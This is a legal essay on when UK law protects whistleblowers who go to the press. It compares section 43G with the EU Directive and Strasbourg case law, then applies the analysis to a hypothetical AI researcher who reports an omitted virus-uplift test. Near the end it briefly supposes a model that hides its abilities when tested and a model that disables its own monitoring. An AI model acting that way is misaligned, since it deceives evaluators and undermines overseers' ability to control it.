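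### Who can fix the problem

If a hospital pharmacist tells her manager that a machine is mislabelling doses, the manager can switch it off within minutes. A newspaper would need time to check the story and could not switch off the machine. Many workplace dangers are similarly unknown to anyone in charge, and a decent employer will act once it learns of them.

The argument for telling the employer first fails if the people in charge ordered the wrongdoing, or know about it and don't care. In an open letter, Protect (2025) reported that 40% of callers to its advice line in 2024 said they had been ignored. People tend to ring an advice line when something has gone wrong, so the proportion among all workers who raise concerns is presumably lower, but it is still high enough to make a strict duty to tell the employer first look unwise.

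Part IVA lets a worker go straight to a regulator without telling the employer first. Bad employers are therefore a good reason to have this second tier, but whether workers should also be able to go straight to the press depends on how well the regulators work.

The main recent evidence is Grant Thornton's *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), which the business department commissioned. The accountancy firm reviewed 67 publications, interviewed 14 whistleblowers, eight employers and 13 prescribed persons, and ran six focus groups, mostly in late 2023. It also analysed the annual reports of prescribed persons. The researchers did not review case law and reached no overall conclusion on whether the framework works. They warned that their evidence leaned towards bad experiences, partly because workers whose employers resolved their concerns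 are hard to find, so the study is weaker evidence of how often a route fails than of how it can fail.

Several whistleblowers said it had not been easy to tell their employer. One had lost faith in the process after an earlier attempt, and another felt restricted by confidentiality agreements for particular projects. But several employers said they were receiving more concerns each year, which one put down to greater awareness and trust.

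Prescribed persons reported receiving 193,260 disclosures over the five years to March 2022, and the number was rising. But 96% came from three sectors, with HMRC, the Care Quality Commission and the Pensions Regulator receiving most of them. The total is also unreliable. After the Pensions Regulator changed its policy, the number it reported fell by 99.9%, so many of the earlier reports may not have been whistleblowing in the legal sense.

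Most of the whistleblowers knew which body to approach, but one prescribed person said that as many as 90% of the disclosures it received were outside its remit. Construction, retail, manufacturing and technology had no prescribed person of their own, and some of the publications suggested that workers there may see no step between their employer and the media. MPs did not reliably help. One whistleblower's MP wrote to ministers several times and got generic replies, and another whistleblower's MP never answered.

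Even a regulator with the right remit may do nothing. The charity Protect objects in *Responding to the publication of the government's Employment Rights Bill* that nobody who receives a whistleblower's concern has to investigate it. Law360's *MPs Call For Whistleblower-Handling Probe As AGM Hijacked* reports that a group of MPs wanted an independent investigation into how the Financial Conduct Authority treats whistleblowers, although their call does not show that the regulator was at fault.

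Section 43G partly answers this objection, because the regulator's inaction helps to show that going public was reasonable. The Act is less helpful to workers who have no regulator to tell. If their employer is merely complacent, they normally have to tell the employer first, and they can lose their anonymity by doing so. If a worker emails a director in January and the same facts appear in a newspaper in June, the director can easily guess the source.

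The order of the tiers is easy to defend when the whistleblower is a nurse, whose regulator can inspect the ward, but much harder to defend when the worker's industry has no regulator.

### Harm to other people

A mistaken accusation can do more lasting harm in public than inside a company. Suppose a bookkeeper thinks a colleague has been paying company money to a business he owns, but the directors had approved the payments. If she tells her manager, the colleague's distress is likely to be brief, but if she tells the local newspaper, anyone who searches for his name may find the accusation for years. Going public can also expose patient records or trade secrets unrelated to the wrongdoing.

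But section 43G already requires the worker to reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, and its reasonableness test covers other people's confidences. Why should a worker who satisfies both also have to meet one of the section's preconditions?

The best argument for telling the employer or a regulator first is that the worker needs only a reasonable belief that the information is true, and a reasonable belief can be mistaken. Telling them first gives someone with more information a chance to find the mistake before it hurts anyone. This works best when the delay does little harm. Secrecy also harms innocent people, such as families who keep using an unsafe heater because nobody has told them about the danger. The risk to reputations justifies a short delay to check the facts, but it is a poor reason to expect a worker to go through months of internal appeals.

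### Giving employers a reason to listen

A worker's freedom to go public depends partly on how the employer behaves, so an employer can protect itself by investigating complaints promptly and not punishing the people who make them.

There is a little evidence that employers respond to this kind of pressure. One employer told Grant Thornton that its senior managers took a concern more seriously if the law might protect it, because it then posed a greater risk to the organisation. This comes from a single interview about legal protection in general. The researchers also found that more organisations had adopted whistleblowing procedures, but could not tell whether the cause was the 1998 Act, sector regulation or employers' own wish to manage risk.

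A cynical employer might ignore workers' concerns because it expects few of them to risk their jobs by relying on section 43G. Protecting every disclosure to the press would increase the pressure on that employer. It would also remove the advantage of investigating properly, because an employer that did so would be as exposed as one that shredded the complaint. Protect wants employers to have a legal duty to investigate. That seems a better solution, since it would not depend on a worker being willing to go to a journalist.

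### Knowing in advance

The most serious objection to the third tier is that workers have to decide whether to speak before anyone can tell them if doing so is reasonable. The government's *Whistleblowing guidance for employers* says that a worker must use "the proper channels" to be protected. That makes sense for a regulator with a published remit, but whether a newspaper is a proper channel depends on a judgment that a tribunal may not make for years.

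Some publications in the Grant Thornton study made a similar complaint about the public interest requirement, arguing that workers may keep quiet if they cannot predict whether the law will protect them. The problem is worse under section 43G, where workers have to predict the answers to several such questions.

Defenders of the test can fairly reply that any fixed rule would produce bad results. A compulsory wait of 90 days would be too long for a gas leak and too short for a complicated audit. Flexibility also helps some workers, including Josie Stewart, whose reasons for choosing the BBC would have been hard to anticipate in a statute. But the worker bears most of the risk created by the uncertainty, and usually has less money for legal advice than the employer.

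Parliament could combine a rule with a standard by guaranteeing protection to workers who have told a regulator and waited for a fixed period, while keeping the reasonableness test for everyone else.

### The EU's more definite rules

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 comes close to such a guarantee. It does not apply in Britain, and Kingsley Napley's *Whistleblowing in the UK* (2023) says the UK will not implement it. Article 15 sets out when the Directive protects a "public disclosure" of information, and Article 6 adds a condition about the information's truth.

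| Point | Sections 43G and 43H | The Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Reasonable belief that the information and any allegation are substantially true | Reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true at the time |
| Earlier report | To the employer or a prescribed person; no minimum wait | To a public authority, whether or not the worker told the employer first; no appropriate action within three months, or up to six in justified cases |
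| Retaliation | Reasonable belief that the employer will inflict a detriment for telling it or a prescribed person | Reasonable grounds to believe that telling an authority carries a risk of retaliation |
| Cover-up | Reasonable belief that telling the employer is likely to lead to loss of evidence, and no prescribed person for the failure | Reasonable grounds to believe that an authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for example because evidence may disappear or the authority is colluding |
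| Serious danger | The failure is exceptionally serious | Reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest |
| Personal gain | Rules out protection | No equivalent condition |
| Reasonableness | A further test in every case | No equivalent test |

Neither system is more generous on every point. Suppose a technician finds that her company is selling ordinary olive oil as extra virgin. She tells the managing director in January, hears nothing, and goes to a newspaper in August. In Britain, she has met the requirement to report earlier and has a good argument that she acted reasonably. Under Article 15, her report to the managing director is not enough because she never told an authority. She would need one of the other grounds, and mislabelled oil is unlikely to count as an emergency.

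Now suppose she told the food regulator in January and it took no action. By August, Article 15 would protect her without her having to argue that a newspaper was the right recipient. In Britain she would still have to satisfy the reasonableness test. Article 15 leaves some room for dispute, since a regulator might call a single letter to the company "appropriate action", but under it the technician has a much better idea of whether she is protected.

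The Directive also deals better with a bad regulator, because Article 15 protects a worker who goes public after reasonably suspecting that officials are colluding with the company. Section 43G does not list suspected collusion among the grounds for going public.

However, British law covers more kinds of wrongdoing. As Kingsley Napley notes, the Directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, while section 43B covers breaches of a legal obligation from any source. Member states can give workers more protection than the Directive requires, and Article 15 leaves in place national systems that specifically protect people who go to the press.

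### Article 10 and the *Guja* criteria

The European Convention on Human Rights is separate from the EU and still binds Britain. Article 10 protects freedom of expression, but lets states restrict it where necessary in a democratic society, including to protect reputations and confidential information. According to legalblog.ie's summary of the case law, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has applied this to employees, who owe their employer loyalty and discretion but also depend on their job for a living.

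In *Guja v Moldova* (2008), the head of the press office at the Prosecutor General's Office gave a newspaper two letters. In one, a senior politician had intervened on behalf of police officers who faced prosecution for mistreating detainees. The office dismissed him. The court considered six criteria:

- whether he had another effective channel for the disclosure;
- the public interest in the information;
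- whether the information was authentic;
- the harm to the employer;
- whether he acted in good faith;
- the severity of the penalty.

The court said an employee should normally go to a superior or another competent authority first, and to the public only as a last resort. Guja won because he had no other effective channel. Moldovan law gave him no procedure for reporting the matter, and the Prosecutor General had known about the letters for months without showing any sign of acting.

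*Heinisch v Germany* (2011) concerned a nurse in a Berlin care home who had repeatedly told managers it was understaffed. She then filed a criminal complaint for fraud, and the company dismissed her. Prosecutors dropped the investigation, but the Strasbourg court did not hold this against her, because she could not have known what they would decide. It also accepted that more internal complaints would have achieved nothing. The case supports the British rule against hindsight, but it is less helpful on disclosures to the press because she had gone to prosecutors.

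The most important recent decision is *Halet v Luxembourg*. Raphaël Halet worked for the accountancy firm PwC and gave a journalist 16 documents about the tax affairs of multinational companies. PwC dismissed him, and a criminal court fined him €1,000. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2023), the Luxembourg Court of Appeal thought the public interest in the documents did not outweigh the damage to PwC. A chamber of the Strasbourg court agreed in 2021, but the Grand Chamber found a violation of Article 10 in February 2023, by 12 votes to five (Voorhoof 2023, *Case law Strasbourg Halet v Luxembourg*). Yurttaguel (2024) notes that this was the first such case to involve a fully private employer.

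### Where Strasbourg and section 43G differ

In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights applied the six criteria "without hierarchy or specific order" and made an overall assessment. Under section 43G, by contrast, a worker must meet every condition.

The Grand Chamber still regarded internal reporting as normally the best first step, but it accepted that an employee may go outside if internal channels are unreliable or ineffective, if retaliation is likely, or if the information concerns the very essence of the employer's business. The last exception has no counterpart among the British preconditions. The exception makes sense, because a firm is unlikely to respond to a complaint about the service it exists to sell.

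The Grand Chamber also extended the public interest to conduct that is lawful but reprehensible or controversial. In Britain, Halet would have had difficulty before reaching section 43G, because the tax arrangements were lawful. Unless he reasonably believed they were unlawful, his documents would probably not have tended to show a failure on the statutory list.

*Halet* may also affect how tribunals treat old information. The Luxembourg court had objected that Halet's documents added nothing essential or new to an existing debate. The Grand Chamber replied that a public debate can continue and draw on further information. After *Halet*, a tribunal should be slow to treat repetition alone as decisive. The surgeon in *Jesudason*, who had repeated old complaints, would probably still lose because his hospital was acting on them.

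British law is more generous in other respects. A personal grudge counts against a whistleblower under *Guja*, but in Britain since 2013 it has affected only compensation. Strasbourg also considers how severe the penalty was. The Grand Chamber thought Halet's dismissal and conviction together would deter other whistleblowers, according to ETUC's *Halet v Luxembourg (no. 21884/18)*. Under Part IVA, an employer who gives a worker even a written warning because of a protected disclosure cannot defend it as a mild punishment.

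Foegle (2023), in *New Wine in Old Bottles*, argued that the court had still not given whistleblowers a safe way to speak out. This criticism is fair at least on predictability, because the court's six unranked criteria are no easier to apply in advance than section 43G, even if they may produce a just result in Strasbourg ten years later.

### How far British tribunals must follow

Section 2 of the Human Rights Act 1998 requires a tribunal to take Strasbourg judgments into account, and section 3 requires it to read legislation compatibly with Convention rights "so far as it is possible to do so". In *X v Y* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that section 3 applies to unfair dismissal law even if the employer is a private company. The same reasoning should apply to Part IVA.

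The courts have been willing to interpret the whistleblowing provisions broadly. In *Gilham v Ministry of Justice* (2019), a district judge who had complained about the effects of court reforms was not a "worker" in the ordinary sense because she had no contract. The Supreme Court held that excluding judges from whistleblowing protection discriminated against them in the enjoyment of their freedom of expression, so it interpreted "worker" to include them.

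A tribunal can apply most of the *Guja* criteria under section 43G without stretching its wording. The reasonableness test covers all the circumstances, so the tribunal can weigh the public interest in the information against the harm to the employer and consider whether another channel would have worked. If it ignored those matters, the worker would have a good ground of appeal.

The preconditions are more difficult. A tribunal might interpret the requirement that the employer "will" subject the worker to a detriment to mean a real likelihood, not a certainty. But it probably could not protect a worker who met none of the preconditions and could not use section 43H, even if Strasbourg would. In *Ghaidan v Godin-Mendoza* (2004), the House of Lords held that section 3 does not allow a court to contradict a fundamental feature of an Act, and the preconditions are central to how Part IVA separates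 the third tier from the second. Adding lawful but reprehensible conduct to the list in section 43B would face the same objection. No appellate court seems to have decided either point since *Halet*.

If section 43G cannot be read compatibly with the Convention, neither an Employment Tribunal nor the EAT can declare it incompatible. The worker would have to take the case to the Court of Appeal for a declaration, which would not change the result. An employee may do better to claim ordinary unfair dismissal as well, because a tribunal must also consider Article 10 when it decides whether the employer acted reasonably. Section 6 of the Human Rights Act also requires public employers to act compatibly with Convention rights.

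### The 2026 consultation

In November 2025, Dearden (2025) told Parliament in *Disclosure of Information* that the whistleblowing framework "may not be operating as effectively as intended". The government opened a consultation on 12 October 2026 that closes on 8 January 2027. According to the *Whistleblowing* consultation page, the government is seeking views on how the framework in the Employment Rights Act operates and on options for reform. That scope is broad enough to include all three tiers, but the published summary does not specifically mention disclosure routes or the conditions for going to the press.

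Ministers want a framework that is "simple for workers and employers to understand and use" (quoted in Ward-Brennan, *'Moral hazard'*, 2026). Section 43G seems unlikely to be that simple without something like the fixed waiting period in Article 15.

Most of the ideas Grant Thornton collected on disclosure routes would strengthen the first two tiers. They include a duty on organisations to have reasonable procedures for handling concerns, more regulators for particular sectors, a central body to receive disclosures, and better guidance on finding the right recipient. None of the seven suggestions in the study's summary would change the conditions for telling the press directly.

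Some could change them indirectly, though. A central body with a remit for every kind of wrongdoing would give workers in unregulated industries somewhere to report it. But those workers could then no longer rely on the cover-up precondition, which applies only where no prescribed person covers the failure. If the new body were slow or ineffective, they would be worse off than now, unless Parliament also let them go public when they reasonably believed that the body would not act.

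## What an AI employee must show before a media disclosure is protected

The leading British cases on going to the press come from hospitals, a shop chain, a conservation charity and a government department. None involves an AI developer, so any answer for an AI researcher is an inference from other sectors.

A hypothetical researcher in London works for the British subsidiary of an American AI developer. In March she helps test whether the company's new model makes it easier for untrained people to plan the production of a dangerous virus. Of the 20 volunteers who use the model, 11 write a plan that experts consider workable, compared with 3 of the 20 who have only a search engine. The company releases the model in April. Its safety report describes an earlier, easier test, leaves this one out, and concludes that the model gives novices "no meaningful help".

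On 4 May she emails the results to her manager and points out the omission. He replies that the team is looking into it. She sends a reminder on 1 June and gets no reply. On 6 July she describes the test to a reporter at a national newspaper, and the company dismisses her when the story appears. It admits that it dismissed her because of the story, so her claim for automatically unfair dismissal depends on whether section 43G of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* protects what she told the reporter.

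### Finding a failure on the list

The company's best argument is probably that it did nothing unlawful. No British statute seems to require AI developers to publish safety reports, let alone include every bad result, and dishonesty is not on the list of relevant failures. The researcher needs a reasonable belief that her information tended to show one of the listed failures. The two most promising are danger to health or safety and breach of a legal obligation.

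The health and safety heading does not require anyone to have broken the law. The employee would argue that the public is in danger now because a product on sale helps people plan how to make a virus. The company would reply that a plan is not a virus, and that nobody will be harmed unless a user commits a serious crime. The Act weakens the second argument because it does not require the employer to be the source of the danger. The first argument is fair, and how far she can answer it depends on the details of the test.

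The most important detail is which version of the model the volunteers used. Developers often test a version without safeguards to find out what the model could do at worst. If the released version refuses to discuss viruses, a result from the version without safeguards is weak evidence of danger to the public, unless she also has evidence that users can get round the refusals. She should keep the test plan, which records the version, as well as the results.

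Other AI dangers fit this heading less easily. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a similar point about American law in Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* He thought public health might cover some catastrophic risks, but was less sure about risks such as AI systems that manipulate people.

To rely on the legal obligation heading, she must have had an actual duty in mind. A promise in the company's own safety policy is not enough unless a contract or statute makes it binding. The most useful duty may be in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which forbids large-scale AI developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their most powerful models. Section 43B covers breaches of foreign law, so she can rely on this Act in London. The company could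 reply that its statement was honest and reasonable, which the Californian Act allows, or that the model fell below the Act's threshold of 10^26 computing operations. She does not have to win those arguments, since a reasonable belief is enough. But her belief will look much more convincing if she named the Act in her May email than if her lawyer found it after the dismissal.

An early draft of the safety report with the result struck out would be good evidence of deliberate concealment. Concealment is also on the list of relevant failures, but it counts only if the hidden information concerns another relevant failure, so the employee cannot rely on it in place of the other two headings.

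### Believing an uncertain result

The researcher must also reasonably believe that everything she tells the reporter is substantially true. Evaluation results are often uncertain, but a statement about an uncertain result can still be true. These are five things she might say, from the easiest to defend to the hardest:

- 11 of 20 volunteers with the model wrote a workable plan, against 3 of 20 without it;
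- the safety report does not mention this test;
- the model helps novices to plan the production of a virus;
- the company left the result out on purpose;
- the model will cause an epidemic.

She can prove the first two claims with documents. The third goes beyond the figures, but they support it fairly well. If the model made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. For the fourth, she needs something like the struck-out draft. Nothing in the test supports the fifth, and on the strict approach in *Korashi*, she could lose protection for the other four by adding it.

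As a specialist, she has to look at the evidence available to her. A tribunal would expect her to have read the volunteers' transcripts, asked how the experts marked the plans and checked for any later test. If her manager had replied in June with a second test of 200 volunteers that found no difference, she could not simply keep believing the first. He did not reply, so she has no new reason to doubt it. A dated note of what she checked and a colleague's view that the analysis was sound would be good evidence.

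An AI employee should have little trouble showing that she did not go to the media for personal gain. Many AI employees own shares in their employer, so a damaging story may well cost them money. The company would have a better argument if she had already accepted a job at a rival that wanted the story published.

### The email to her manager

To meet the precondition, she relies on the email of 4 May, which contained the same figures and the same complaint about the safety report. If she also tells the reporter about a hacking test she never raised at work, the email does not cover that disclosure.

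It matters that her manager works for the British subsidiary, which is her employer. If she had emailed only the American parent's head of safety, section 43C might have protected that email, because the parent was responsible for the report. But section 43G(2)(c) refers to an earlier disclosure "to his employer" or to a prescribed person, not to other responsible parties, so the company could argue that an email to the parent doesn't count. The researcher could answer this if the company's procedure told staff to report to the parent, since doing so would legally count as telling her employer. Anyone who works for a subsidiary would be safer copying in a local manager.

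AI staff also raise many of their concerns in internal chat channels. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes how Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, asked to discuss the company's cloud contract with Israel at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted links to news articles in internal channels, and says the company deleted those containing the word "genocide". Whether a post like this counts as telling the employer would depend on who was in the channel and what the post said. Whistleblowing International Network's *A Tech Workers Guide to Whistleblowing* advises workers to tell someone with authority to act on the concern. An email to a named manager avoids this uncertainty, and the worker can save a copy before losing access to the company's systems.

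### If she fears that the company will destroy the evidence

If she has told nobody because she saw a director order staff to delete the records of another embarrassing test, she could try to use the concealment precondition. It is available only if no prescribed person covers the failure.

The Health Secretary is probably a prescribed person for the virus test, so an employee probably can't use this precondition for one of the most alarming results an AI company could hide.

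It is more likely to be available if the missing result showed that the model hides its abilities when it detects a test, since no entry on the list clearly covers that. If the missing result came from the virus test, she might instead argue that the relevant failure was the breach of Californian law, for which the British list has no obvious recipient. But a tribunal could well reply that her complaint was really about the danger to health.

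### Whether it was reasonable

The researcher has a reasonable case on each of the six listed factors, though the company has something to say about all of them.

| Factor | The researcher's case | The company's case |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | A national newspaper checks facts, asks for comment and can leave out dangerous details | An MP or the Health Secretary could have looked into it without publicity |
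| Seriousness | A man-made virus could kill a great many people | The evidence is one small test of written plans |
| Continuing or future failure | The model is on sale and the report is uncorrected | The company has strengthened the safeguards since April |
| Confidences owed to others | She gave the reporter only totals | She revealed which outside laboratory had designed the test |
| Response to the earlier report | Nine weeks, one reminder and no answer | Repeating the test properly takes three months |
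| Employer's procedure | She emailed the manager whom the policy names | The policy told her to try a hotline next |

The response to her email will probably matter most. If the company was repeating the test and had told her so, nine weeks was too short. If it was repeating the test but never told her, she can say that she had asked and had to act on what she knew.

Her choice of recipient is her weakest point, because the Court of Appeal in *Jesudason* treated outside disclosure as a last resort. Her best answer is that no listed body could make the company correct its safety report. A short letter to an MP in June would have made that answer much stronger. On these facts, I expect most tribunals to find for her on reasonableness. The bigger risk is that a tribunal decides the test result did not tend to show a danger to anybody.

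### Secrets, other people's data and dangerous details

The listed factors do not include the company's own trade secrets, but a tribunal can still ask why the newspaper needed a particular secret. Readers can understand this story without knowing how the company trained the model.

Some of the material does involve duties to others. An outside laboratory may have written the virus questions and supplied them in confidence. The volunteers' names and transcripts are personal data, and knowingly disclosing personal data without the employer's consent can be a crime under the Data Protection Act 2018. That Act has a public interest defence, but a criminal disclosure gets no whistleblowing protection, so relying on the defence is foolish when totals would be enough. Whistleblowing International Network counts more than 100 offences of unauthorised disclosure, most of which concern national security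 or information that public bodies hold. An AI researcher could come across such information when a government agency helps test a model.

The workable plans are a different problem, because they could help somebody make the virus. She can say that the model corrected important mistakes without saying what they were. It would help her to have a message in which she asked the reporter to leave out anything a reader could use.

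### What the company's own policy can change

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave three of eight AI companies a score of 10 for protecting staff who report AI risks to dedicated bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and gave the other five zero. If the researcher works for one of the three and its procedure authorises reports to the AI Security Institute, a report there counts as telling her employer. The company would then have a stronger argument that she went to the newspaper too soon.

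OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) states that the company "does not prohibit" reports to three named American agencies, or to any other national, federal, state or local agency that enforces laws or regulations. That should include a British regulator such as the Health and Safety Executive. It probably excludes the AI Security Institute, which tests models but does not enforce any law. Agreeing not to prohibit a report is also weaker than setting up a procedure for making one, so a tribunal might not treat a report to an outside agency as a disclosure to the employer.

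OpenAI has since revised the policy. When it announced the new version, it named agencies including the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the California Attorney General, who enforces California's AI Act. According to OpenAI's table of contents, the revised document covers AI safety concerns separately from misconduct and has a country appendix, which is the best place for an employee in London to start.

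Other companies had published less by the end of 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic had no public policy in November, though the company had described three reporting channels. In December, Transformer expected Anthropic to publish a policy within days. Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent company, answered Transformer's questions about publishing theirs.

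AIWI, a Berlin group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, warns that internal policies do not create enforceable rights unless their wording is explicit. It was writing mainly about American employees, whom a company can usually dismiss at will. In Britain a policy has some legal effect even if the contract disclaims it, because Part IVA takes account of authorised procedures. But no company seems likely to authorise staff to contact a newspaper, so a policy will normally affect a media disclosure only through the reasonableness test.

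### If she had not told the company first

The researcher is in a much worse position if she rings the newspaper in April without first emailing anybody, because she must then meet one of the other preconditions or show that the failure is exceptionally serious.

Fear of retaliation is the precondition most likely to apply, but general evidence about the industry will not prove it. AIWI cites American figures showing that in 95% of the retaliation cases the Securities and Exchange Commission documented, the person had first reported internally. This does not show how often people who report internally face retaliation. Most whistleblowers start inside the company, so most victims of retaliation will have done so too. The researcher needs evidence about her own employer, such as a colleague losing his place on a project after questioning a safety report.

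A threat to her shares could also count. The Information reports that OpenAI was criticised in 2024 for a policy, since withdrawn, that required departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned. If an employer threatened to take away the researcher's shares for complaining to her manager or a regulator, that would be strong evidence that she would suffer a detriment. A threat that applied only to public criticism would be much weaker evidence, because this precondition concerns what happens to workers who tell the employer or a prescribed person.

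### If she posts it on social media

If she sends the email in May and waits until July, but then posts her summary on social media instead of contacting a newspaper, only the reasonableness test becomes harder to meet.

No reporter or editor would check the post, so the researcher would have to show that she took the same care herself. Care matters most with dangerous details, because deleting a post may achieve little once people have copied it. A post that links to the safety report, gives the two totals and says that the company has not replied is much easier to defend than an angry 20-minute video.

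Her audience matters too. If most of her followers work on biosecurity, she can argue that they were well placed to judge the result and press the company about it. If she had first offered the story to a newspaper, the tribunal would want to know why the newspaper didn't publish it. Posting figures that a reporter could not confirm would look reckless, but the rejection would count less against her if the newspaper had found the subject too technical. I think she would lose more often than if she had gone to a newspaper, but the post could still be protected.

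### If she publishes the full technical files

If she uploads the whole test folder, she will almost certainly lose, even if everything in it is true. The public did not need the workable plans, the laboratory's questions or the company's code to learn that the safety report was incomplete. Publishing the plans might also be an offence under counter-terrorism or export control law, depending on what they contain.

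An earlier protected interview would not necessarily save her. The company would say it dismissed her for the upload, and in *Stewart* the tribunal protected the civil servant's interview but not the emails she leaked.

Giving the folder privately to the reporter is less dangerous, but it still puts the plans on a computer that may be easier to hack than the company's. She could prove the figures by showing the reporter the page of totals. If she gets the evidence by downloading folders she has no reason to open, the company can say it dismissed her for that, as the school did successfully in *Bolton School v Evans*.

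### An open letter, and the dispute at Google DeepMind

Many AI employees who speak publicly do so in open letters. If the researcher and 200 colleagues sign one that calls the company reckless and demands that it put safety before profit, she has no protection, even if they send it to the company first, because the letter contains no information that tends to show a relevant failure.

Real letters often demand reform or state opinions. An open letter that AI employees published in 2024 asked companies to set up anonymous reporting channels, encourage open criticism and stop punishing people who go public, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections*. When Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026 over its military work, she told colleagues in a letter that she no longer believed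 its technology would "have a net positive impact on society", as quoted in Biddle (2026), *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. That statement is an opinion, however well founded, but she has also spoken publicly about particular contracts, and a tribunal would have to consider each of those statements separately.

The researcher's letter could qualify if it included her test results. Each signatory would also need to reasonably believe its contents and personally meet one of the preconditions. A colleague who had never raised the matter could not rely on the researcher's May email, so people who plan to sign such a letter should first sign the internal complaint.

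A non-disparagement clause also has most effect on opinions in an open letter, as staff at Google DeepMind in Britain found in late 2026. After two of its researchers resigned in October over military contracts, colleagues began to check their own contracts for the same clause, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). They found a lifetime ban on criticising the company. The Washington Post reported their protest on 3 November. Dozens joined an internal discussion about the clause, and some compared it to Orwell's *1984*, according to Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026).

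Staff also petitioned managers to remove the ban. According to the A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, Google told the Post that it did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left, and that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". It had begun to remove the clause from new contracts but had not changed the old ones. Breese reports that an executive gave Google's UK staff the same assurance about leavers that week.

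If the researcher in the example had signed such a clause, section 43J would stop the company from using it against her for the July interview, provided she met the conditions in section 43G. Section 43J would not stop the company from using the clause against her for a letter of opinion.

One DeepMind employee told the Post that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". It can have that effect. Liguori was prepared to lose her job, but told Breese that the risk of Google suing her was "different". She spoke out before the company gave its assurance.

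That assurance is useful but narrow. As reported, it covers only former staff, so current staff remain bound. It also covers only criticism, so Google could still enforce a promise to keep test results confidential. Someone who relied on the assurance could argue that Google was no longer free to sue, but a signed change to the contract would be much safer.

According to AIWI, OpenAI had already dropped similar terms from future contracts after the 2024 row and released former employees from existing ones, except where the obligation was mutual. Anthropic had also removed them from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raise safety concerns. OpenAI's release gives former staff more certainty than Google's assurance because it ended the obligation.

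### If the danger cannot wait

In the last variation, an emergency, the researcher learns at ten o'clock one night that the company will publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, at nine the next morning. Anyone could then run a copy without safeguards, and the release would be irreversible. She knows about the virus test and sees a message in which the managing director overrules the safety team. She rings a newspaper, which publishes the story online at midnight.

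Under section 43H she needs no precondition if the failure is exceptionally serious. The scale of the possible harm and the fact that nobody could undo the release are strong points in her favour. The company would answer that the chance of an epidemic is tiny and that the evidence is still one test of 40 people. No tribunal seems to have decided how to treat a small chance of an enormous disaster. I think she has a fair case because the company's safety team had objected and the public had been told the opposite, but a lawyer could not promise her a win.

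The choice of a newspaper needs more explanation than it did in July. A midnight story might shame the company into stopping, but it could also alert people who would misuse the weights to download them at nine. The company would say that she should have rung the police or the AI Security Institute. She could reply that neither was likely to stop a lawful product launch within 11 hours. Her case would be stronger if she had tried one of them anyway, and if the story left out how the model had helped. She should also email the directors before she rings the newspaper, so that she can fall back on section 43G.

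Section 43H is much less likely to protect a researcher who believes, as some in the industry do, that AI systems will escape human control within a few years. The feared harm would be greater than any epidemic, but a forecast about the whole industry is not information about a relevant failure. To have a chance of protection, the researcher would need evidence about a particular system, such as a log of the company's model disabling its own monitoring, and a reason why the public had to know before anyone else could act.
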